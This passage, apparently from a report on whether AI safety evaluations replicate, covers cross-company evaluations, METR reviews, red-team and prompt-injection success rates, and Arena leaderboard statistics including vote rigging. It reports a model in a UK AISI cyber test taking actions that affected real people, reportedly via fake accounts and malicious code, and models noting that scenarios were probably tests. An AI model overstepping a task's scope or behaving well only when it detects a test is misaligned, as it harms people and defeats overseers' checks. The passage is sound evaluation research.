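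Anthropic's researchers relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, so the exchange gives no direct evidence about whether human ratings replicate. They acknowledged that this reliance could introduce bias. They also noted that much of their software didn't run OpenAI's models the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. The exchange shows that a company's tests can fit its own models better than a competitor's, which is a reason to have both companies grade a shared sample of replies.

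### A second reading of the same evidence

An outside group can also check a safety conclusion without collecting new data. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

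A review like this can show whether a conclusion follows from the evidence given for it, but not whether collecting the evidence again would give the same results. Reviewers who see only the company's own report may also never learn of anything the company left out.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Two groups can therefore agree on the overall risk and still disagree about whether a model has passed a particular threshold, much as two panels can agree on nearly every label and reach different release decisions.

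In a 2026 case, the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examines those runs, and the institute published its own investigation at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were more likely to realise they were being tested.

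The second explanation would be a serious problem for replication. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, repeating the test could give the same reassuring result every time without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers saw signs of this in the 2025 exchange, when o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test.

### The chatbot changes too

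The Mythos 5 runs also show how much can depend on chance. If each run had the same 21% chance of going wrong (9 out of 43), an institute that did five runs would have seen no trouble about 31% of the time, and one that did ten runs would have seen none about 10% of the time.

Randomness in a chatbot's wording can change its score a lot. In one 2026 benchmark, a model's score for referring people in crisis to help ranged from 2 to 10 over five runs. A single run could have produced either score. Reporting only the median could hide this variation, since scores of 10, 10, 10, 9 and 2 have a median of 10.

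Averages over many prompts are more stable than results on individual prompts. Suppose a chatbot always answers 90 of 100 prompts safely and has a 50% chance of giving an unsafe reply to each of the other ten. Its expected rate of unsafe replies is 5%, and the rate will be between 2% and 8% in nearly every run. But on average, five of those ten prompts will get a different result from one run to the next, even if the raters never make a mistake.

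Testers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. The institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed this setting. It makes tests easier to repeat, but the public normally uses the chatbot with the randomness left in, and a dangerous reply that appears once in 20 attempts may never appear at temperature zero.

The company may also change the model between two evaluations. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI rolled back updates that had made its models sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. One team testing ChatGPT while those updates were in place and another testing it after the rollback could have correctly reached opposite conclusions about the same product. If a company doesn't announce an update, the second team may attribute the difference to the first team's raters.

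Open models avoid much of this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Researchers can still download Llama-3.1 405B and repeat the 2024 pilot, although they would need to match details such as the numerical precision at which the model runs. With a closed model, outsiders can no longer collect new replies once the company withdraws the old version.

### Separating the causes

When a repeated evaluation gives a different score, the raters, the chatbot or the prompts may be responsible. A second team can separate them by changing one at a time:

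1. **Re-rate the saved replies.** New raters judge the original replies, so the chatbot and the prompts can't have caused any difference.
2. **Regenerate the replies.** The team sends the original prompts to the chatbot again, and the same new raters judge the results.
3. **Write new prompts.** The team writes prompts of the same kind, collects replies from the same version of the chatbot, and has the same raters judge them.

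Suppose the results are:

| Raters | Replies | Prompts | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Saved | Original | 6% |
| New | Saved | Original | 9% |
| New | Regenerated | Original | 12% |
| New | Newly generated | New | 8% |

The new raters are stricter, which adds 3 percentage points. The regenerated replies are less safe, which adds another 3, and the new prompts are milder, which takes away 4. If the second team had changed all three at once, it would have compared 6% with 8% and might have announced a successful replication, although the results were close only because the changes nearly cancelled out.

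The rise from 9% to 12% could come from random sampling or from an update to the chatbot. If the old version is still available, the team can generate a second batch of replies from it and see how much the score varies by chance. If it isn't, the new raters can score several saved runs from the original study instead. If they find 8%, 9% and 10% unsafe replies in three old runs, then 12% suggests that the chatbot has changed, though three runs is a small sample.

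The raters in the second step should judge old and new replies mixed together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they might become stricter between the two batches, or expect a newer model to be safer. It also helps if some of the original raters judge a sample of the saved replies again. If they also find 9% unsafe this time, the first increase more likely came from standards changing over time than from the choice of new raters.

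The differences don't always add up this way. For example, the new raters might be stricter only about medical advice, so the effect of changing raters would depend on how many of the prompts are medical. Researchers could find this out only by having the original raters judge the replies to the new prompts too.

A second team can fully check the first team's result only if the first team saved the chatbot's replies, along with the prompts, settings, model version and date. With only a published score, the second team has no replies to re-rate. If the company has also withdrawn the model, nobody can find out whether the original raters were unusually strict or the chatbot was unusually unsafe.

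## Are red-team results reproducible?

People red-team a chatbot either to find ways it can fail or to estimate how often it fails. A second team can check a reported failure by running the same attempt again. Checking a rate is harder, because a rate is meaningful only for a defined population of attempts. The second team needs to know who the attackers were, what they were trying to achieve, how many tries they had and what counted as success.

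### Running the same attempt again

A real failure may not reappear on the next run, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, including on the models they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but many attacks failed against the same model the second time.

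Some drop was likely because the organisers chose attacks that had succeeded once, which favours attacks that succeeded by chance. A single failed rerun is weak evidence that the original report was wrong, since an attack that works half the time will fail in about half its reruns.

### A rate of what?

One exercise can produce several attack success rates. The competitors made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, failed in 0.5% of attempts but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, but about three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios.

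Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. One of their examples is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 replies to each harmful request, and a program picked the most harmful-looking one for judging. The older method focused on preparing the prompt and then collected only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

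Extra tries make a large difference. If each try has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 64%. Extra tries can also reverse a comparison between two chatbots:

| | Success on one try | Any success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest | 5% | 5% |
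| Chatbot B has a 2% chance of failing on every request | 2% | 64% |

Two teams could correctly rank chatbots A and B in opposite orders, because B is safer when a user asks once and A is safer when a user keeps asking.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repeating requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, using 160 requests from another team's study. That team had reported a 31% success rate when it used no attack method and collected one reply to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies to each request, with the model's randomness setting raised, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies used different automated judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack may come from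 repetition.

Published reports don't always give enough detail to work out what was counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a test in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, for a total of 1,640, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful reply in five was enough to count, a second team that collected one reply per prompt would expect fewer than four failures from the same model.

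The requests can also be less harmful than intended. Those 160 requests were meant to break AI providers' rules, but one only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, clearly not break them in two, and be borderline in seven. A high success rate on such a list may partly reflect the chatbot answering reasonable questions.

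### Did the attack work?

People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowd workers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement among the attacker and the other three raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

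The figure for the full scale is low partly because Fleiss's kappa normally counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing just as much as a 0 and a 4. But a kappa of 0.55 on a yes-or-no question still reflects plenty of disagreement. The choice of measure also affected the study's conclusions. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and its safety, but scores from a program that rated the replies for harm showed that larger models were harder to attack, at least among those that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

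Most recent studies use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then applied eight automated evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3.

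| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Range across all eight automated evaluators | 3.5–6.7% | 1.9–7.7% |

A team using the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was the more robust model, while a team using OpenAI Moderation could have concluded the opposite. In both cases, the difference between the models seems to come largely from the evaluator. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the human annotator counted as successes, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator didn't count. Of those, 32 appear to have been refusals, many probably flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

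This was the worst case. The other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and HarmBench's gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the researchers assigned the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but nearly all of those were obvious failures of the attack. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the researcher labeled as successes.

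Even an evaluator that is equally accurate on two chatbots can make one look safer. The rate it reports is:

reported rate = (share of unsafe replies it catches × true rate) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each give unsafe replies 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each one's replies correctly. But the measured rate is 46% for the first chatbot and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first chatbot's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% of the second's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones.

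Human judges' verdicts can also shift after calibration, when the judges discuss the rules. In a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), people tested chatbots for television, meal and travel advice, including by red teaming. Annotators then decided whether each chatbot had broken its rules. Of their clear verdicts, 29% were "yes" before calibration (185 of 630) and 18% afterwards (49 of 267). The second set is much smaller and may cover a different mix of conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. NIST's definition of a violation is also unusually broad because it includes withholding permitted information. Another team that counted only harmful disclosures could get a lower rate from the same conversations.

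### When nobody finds a failure

A red team that finds nothing has shown only that failures are probably rarer than some limit. If a chatbot fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A chatbot that gets through 300 red-team attempts without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. At that rate, it would pass all 300 attempts about 5% of the time.

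Kaur works out what this means for tests of realistic size, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests:

| True failure rate | Clean attempts needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 520 attempts are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |

Finding no failures in 520 requests is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 attempts, two laboratories that each send it 520 requests would both report no failures about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so their agreement would be weak evidence that such failures don't occur.

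These figures assume independent attempts, but one person's attempts are not independent. People adjust each attempt based on earlier replies. They also return to the same ideas and miss the same possibilities. If someone never thinks to ask about medicines, a hundred more attempts by that person may reveal nothing about medical advice.

A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. Suppose 20 people make 50 attempts each and none succeeds. If ρ is 0.1, their 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and applies the same reasoning to families of similar prompts rather than to people.

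Kaur goes further for attackers who adapt as they go, counting an expert's whole campaign as one trial even if it includes a hundred attempts, each responding to the last. An independent replication then requires a different person to start again without the first expert's notes. This count may understate how much the expert learned, but the campaign is the right unit for asking whether another expert would get the same result.

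The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how good the attackers are. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to find nothing in a safe model as in an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If the team also breaks 85% of the safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing in a safe one (15% against 10%). Laboratories can estimate how often a team breaks unsafe models by sending it against a model that they know has the flaw. Kaur says that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result.

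### Who is attacking

A few people usually account for much of what a red team finds. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 crowd workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were consistently better at attacking than others. Pay probably affected the attacks too. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with a few words changed. The main comparisons between models held when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, but the overall success rate reflects this particular group of workers and pay scheme.

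Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, also depended on a few skilled people. One participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other families of widely reusable attacks each came from a single person. If the organisers had run the competition again without the participant who contributed the 63 attacks, they might have missed their most striking finding.

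The ranking of the models was more stable and changed little during the competition. Most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), so uneven attention probably doesn't explain it. But this is not a replication, because many of the same people presumably took part throughout and could reuse what had worked. The later rerun used only attacks that had already succeeded, and success rates rose to between 2.5% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been by far the most vulnerable, failed against 45% of the attacks, fewer than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%).

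Three other recent exercises differed widely in their participants, time limits and pay. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested whether new training made GPT-5-Mini harder to attack. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited people from stereotyped groups. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a contest with 11 tasks.

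| Exercise | Attackers | Time or pay | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 remote workers in the United States | Bounty, usually $510 per combination of system and task type | 36.2% for the original model, 11.7% after training, 7.1% with an added output monitor |
| *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* | 20 people from stereotyped groups | 45 minutes | 52 of 82 attempts, with 14 more ambiguous |
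| Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 active contestants | 10 days | About 98% of contestants solved the introductory task and 34% the final one |

No one can tell from these figures which systems were safest, because the same people in the contest would have had a success rate near 100% or near a third depending on which task the organisers set. In the 45-minute sessions, the rate was 63% if ambiguous results counted as failures and 80% if they counted as successes. Those attempts also ranged from one message to 26, so they involved very different amounts of work.

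Comparisons within an exercise are more trustworthy. *IH-Challenge* used the same worker pool and payment scheme for all three systems, so the drop from 36.2% to 7.1% probably reflects a real improvement. The drop may understate the improvement, because workers made more attempts per task against the stronger systems and still succeeded less often.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers used crowd workers and others licensed professionals. Incentives included fixed pay, prizes and appeals to help make AI safer. The review does not report how much each of these conditions changes the results.

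The same team did test the effect of instructions, with a language model playing the attacker. They rewrote five sets of real instructions into 45 versions and used them to generate 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. These two results are less solid than the number of attacks suggests, because each of the five original sets either had examples or didn't, and other differences between the sets could explain the gap. People may also respond to instructions differently from a language model. Still, a second team that writes its own instructions can't assume that it is running the same test.

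Background is the least understood of these influences. People who are often the target of a stereotype may notice harmful replies that others miss, or think of different ways to provoke them, but one group's success rate can't show whether they do. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test this because they collected demographic data anonymously and couldn't link it to the attacks.

### Two teams against one model

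No published study appears to have had two independent human teams red-team the same unchanged model and compared their findings. That would be the most direct test of whether red-team results replicate, so the evidence is all indirect.

One event came close to having the right set-up to test reproducibility. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at a 2024 security conference in which two teams of red teamers attacked AI products from four companies. The organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the red-teaming part of NIST's pilot, in which 457 people had enrolled. The paper doesn't compare the two teams' results. Even if it did, teams picked from the same group of top scorers would probably resemble each other more than teams from two laboratories would.

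In an informal comparison, Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models and found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the crowd workers' 38,961 attacks. The crowd workers also never tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code. Despite its many attempts, one group evidently missed attacks that another group could find. But the staff knew the models well and worked under different conditions, so we can't infer much from this about how far two similar teams would differ.

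### Discovery doesn't need a stable rate

Many red teamers would reply that they want to find problems nobody expected rather than measure a rate, so a second team that finds different problems has done its job. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and limit their criticism to exercises whose success rates people might compare. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* likewise presents red teaming as a way to explore risks and build reusable safety evaluations.

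One reproducible failure proves that the chatbot can fail in that way, even if the attacker was atypical, and developers can start fixing it without knowing how common it is. Requiring every red teamer to follow the same script would make the results more repeatable, but it would also make red teamers less likely to find unexpected failures.

The overlap between two teams' discoveries can still help estimate how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose each team finds 20 kinds and only 5 are the same. A method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total as 20 × 20 / 5 = 80, which would leave 45 kinds that neither team has found. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice some are much easier to find than others, so the true total is probably higher. If the teams shared 18 of their 20, the estimate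 would be about 22, and the developer would have more reason to think the search was nearly complete.

The reply doesn't cover claims that a new model is safer than the old one because red teamers broke it less often. Those claims compare rates, even if the exercise began as a search for surprises. Developers can compare models more repeatably by running a fixed collection of past attacks on both, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their 2,679 attacks. But this measures resistance to known attacks, and it becomes less informative as developers train their models against those attacks and attackers move on to new ones.

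## Are leaderboards built on human votes reproducible?

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard that ranks chatbots by human votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The votes measure preference rather than safety, but a safety leaderboard that collected votes this way would face most of the same problems.

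A ranking built on human votes might be reproducible when statisticians resample the existing votes, but change with other voters and prompts. It might also change by the following month, as new models arrive and people ask for different things.

### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each chatbot one score and predicts votes from the gap between two scores. On the usual 400-point scale:

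chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

Two chatbots with equal scores each win half the time. If A leads by 20 points, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

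It takes many votes to confirm a small lead. With n votes, the 95% interval around a share near one half extends about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) on each side. It would take about 1,160 direct votes between A and B for the interval around A's share (52.9% before rounding) to exclude 50%. Even with that many votes, the observed share would fall below 52.9% by chance about half the time, and the interval would then include 50%. The leader on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead, which predicts a 51% share. Confirming that lead would take about 9,500 direct votes.

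Arena needs fewer direct votes between any two chatbots because it also uses indirect comparisons. If A beats C more often than B does, that is evidence that A is better than B. But this assumes that a single number can describe how good a chatbot is. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits those preferences, and each chatbot's score depends partly on how often it was compared with each of the others.

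### Resampling the votes

Arena publishes a confidence interval for each score and a "rank spread", the range of positions that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best possible position by assuming that its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. Arena's figures from mid-November 2026 show how wide the spread can be. The model names come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings.

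| Position | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

A week later, IT之家 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had dropped five places after losing three points. With a spread of 9 to 50, a five-place drop means very little.

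Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon led Muse Wonder by 15 points. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on that gap is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so an ordinary significance test would find the difference significant.

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking, which is a harsher test than removing votes at random. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and then recalculates every score. The ranking changes it reports are therefore real, though it may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

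| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were surprise losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version above another version of GPT-4. Upsets matter most because a vote affects a score in proportion to how unexpected it is. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a chatbot a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equally rated chatbot would (0.95 against 0.50).

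This result is less alarming than it sounds, because removing two random votes would almost never change first place, and no method can reliably order two models that are practically tied. The basketball data were also more fragile than every chatbot leaderboard in the table except Chatbot Arena. A developer shouldn't put much weight on first place on such a leaderboard, but the finding doesn't show that the 5th and 50th models could easily swap ranks.

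MT-bench was the most stable of the chatbot leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. But it also had only six models, and their scores may have been further apart. The same researchers found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close, so we can't conclude from this comparison that expert voters make a leaderboard more stable.

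### Other voters, other prompts

Confidence intervals describe what would happen with more votes of the same kind. They can't show whether another group of people would agree, and Arena's votes provide little direct evidence on that either. Normally, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page describing one Arena dataset, notes that prompts are almost never reused for another pair of models. Researchers therefore can't use these votes to calculate inter-rater reliability or how often voters would contradict themselves.

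The mix of prompts affects the scores. When Arena counted only votes on software prompts, about a third of the total, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on 22 November shrank from 7 points to 1. A site whose visitors were mostly programmers would have reported a near tie.

Reproducibility also depends on the voting procedure. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these contests favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The new votes also involved longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate both biases and remove them from the scores. Another organisation that built its own voting site would probably introduce its own biases and might not notice them.

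Arena uses the same technique for what it calls style control. If people tend to vote for longer replies, a chatbot can gain votes by writing more. The adjusted model predicts each vote from the gap in scores plus the difference in style:

log-odds that A wins = gap in quality + (effect of style × difference in style)

Correcting for style removes a style's average advantage, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to apply the correction and get different rankings from the same votes. In August 2025, Arena found that style influenced votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it investigated.

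Voters may also favor well-presented errors, since they can't reward accuracy they can't check. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions. That goes too far, because people also vote for replies that solve their problem. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

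Arena has published its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, but only a fraction of the votes. Other researchers can reanalyse those votes, but they would have to recruit their own voters to replicate the ranking.

### Private tests

A company can improve its leaderboard position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, and identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4.

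Choosing the version with the best score inflates that score even if all the versions are equally good, much as publishing only successful experiments inflates results in science. Suppose a company tests 27 identical versions of a model, each with a margin of error of ±10 points. On average, the luckiest will score about 10 points too high. That version's score would probably fall if another laboratory collected new votes on it.

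Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so developers of closed models received more data about what voters ask and prefer. In the researchers' experiments, training on such data raised scores on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts, by up to 112%. This is a relative gain on a related test, so it doesn't show how many points a company could gain on the leaderboard itself. But it suggests that a model can learn to please Arena's voters without improving as much elsewhere.

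Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began labelling a score "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, and it removes the label once the released model has enough fresh votes. The earlier selection doesn't affect fresh votes, but an inflated score will fall only gradually if the old votes still count. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that a company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and that Arena will publish the result.

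The policy still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the conversations. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct the scores, but models with fewer votes still have wider confidence intervals, and their developers receive less data.

Arena also has a commercial interest. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This is a good reason to want an independent check, though it is not evidence that money has influenced the rankings.

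### Rigged and careless votes

Anyone can vote, so a company or its fans could try to rig the result. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. To avoid corrupting the live leaderboard, they ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's ranking.

Min and colleagues' best strategies for promoting a model also used contests in which it didn't appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can help the favoured model overtake it. Voting only when the favoured model appears would leave most contests unused. If Arena picked evenly from 129 models, that model would appear in only about one contest in 65.

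A few hundred fake votes can shift a new model's score even on a leaderboard with millions of votes, because the new model has far fewer votes of its own. If a model has won half of 4,000 contests against equally strong opponents, adding 200 fake wins would raise its share of wins to 52.4% and its score by about 17 points. In mid-November, the gap between first and third place was smaller than that.

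Hiding the models' names offers limited protection. Huang and colleagues cite a separate study, led by Yangsibo Huang, which found that attackers could accurately tell which model had written a reply. That study's team, which included three of Chatbot Arena's creators, proposed requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they could vote and looking for suspicious patterns.

Careless voting can also change the ranking. Huang and colleagues describe another study, in which Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and two models moved by up to five places. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also remove votes from sincere people with unusual tastes.

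### Eleven weeks later

On 7 September 2026, IT之家 listed three Anthropic models at the top of the text leaderboard: Claude Fable 5 with 1,507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1,504. By 22 November, each had lost only two or three points and their order was unchanged, but they had fallen to sixth, seventh and ninth because other models had scored higher.

The September and November rankings are weaker evidence of replication than they look, because they share many votes. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes in September and 45,469 by mid-November. If Arena kept the earlier votes, they made up about 60% of the later total. A 3-point fall in the combined score would then mean that the model's score from the newer votes alone was roughly 7 points lower than in September. That larger drop could still be chance, but combining the votes makes any change look smaller.

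Arena could test stability over time by calculating separate scores from each month's votes. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four other leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### What the votes reveal about safety

A safe chatbot should refuse some requests, and people generally dislike refusals. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), average satisfaction with occasional refusals was only 1.23 when the chatbot gave no explanation and 1.91 when it did. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

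*Let Them Down Easy!* also asked participants what a chatbot ought to do. The type of response the chatbot had given explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, while whether the user meant harm explained about 0.04%. Voters who judge this way could mark down a justified refusal almost as much as an unnecessary one.

Neither study used Arena votes, so neither shows how much refusing lowers a chatbot's rating on the leaderboard. But the drop could be substantial even if harmful requests are uncommon. Two chatbots might do equally well on ordinary prompts, with harmful requests making up 5% of their contests. If the first chatbot refuses all the harmful requests and loses 80% of those votes, its overall share falls to 48.5%, which puts it about 10 rating points behind the other. On 22 November, a 10-point loss would have moved the fifth-placed model to about twelfth. A developer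 who trained a model only to win votes would have a reason to make it refuse less.

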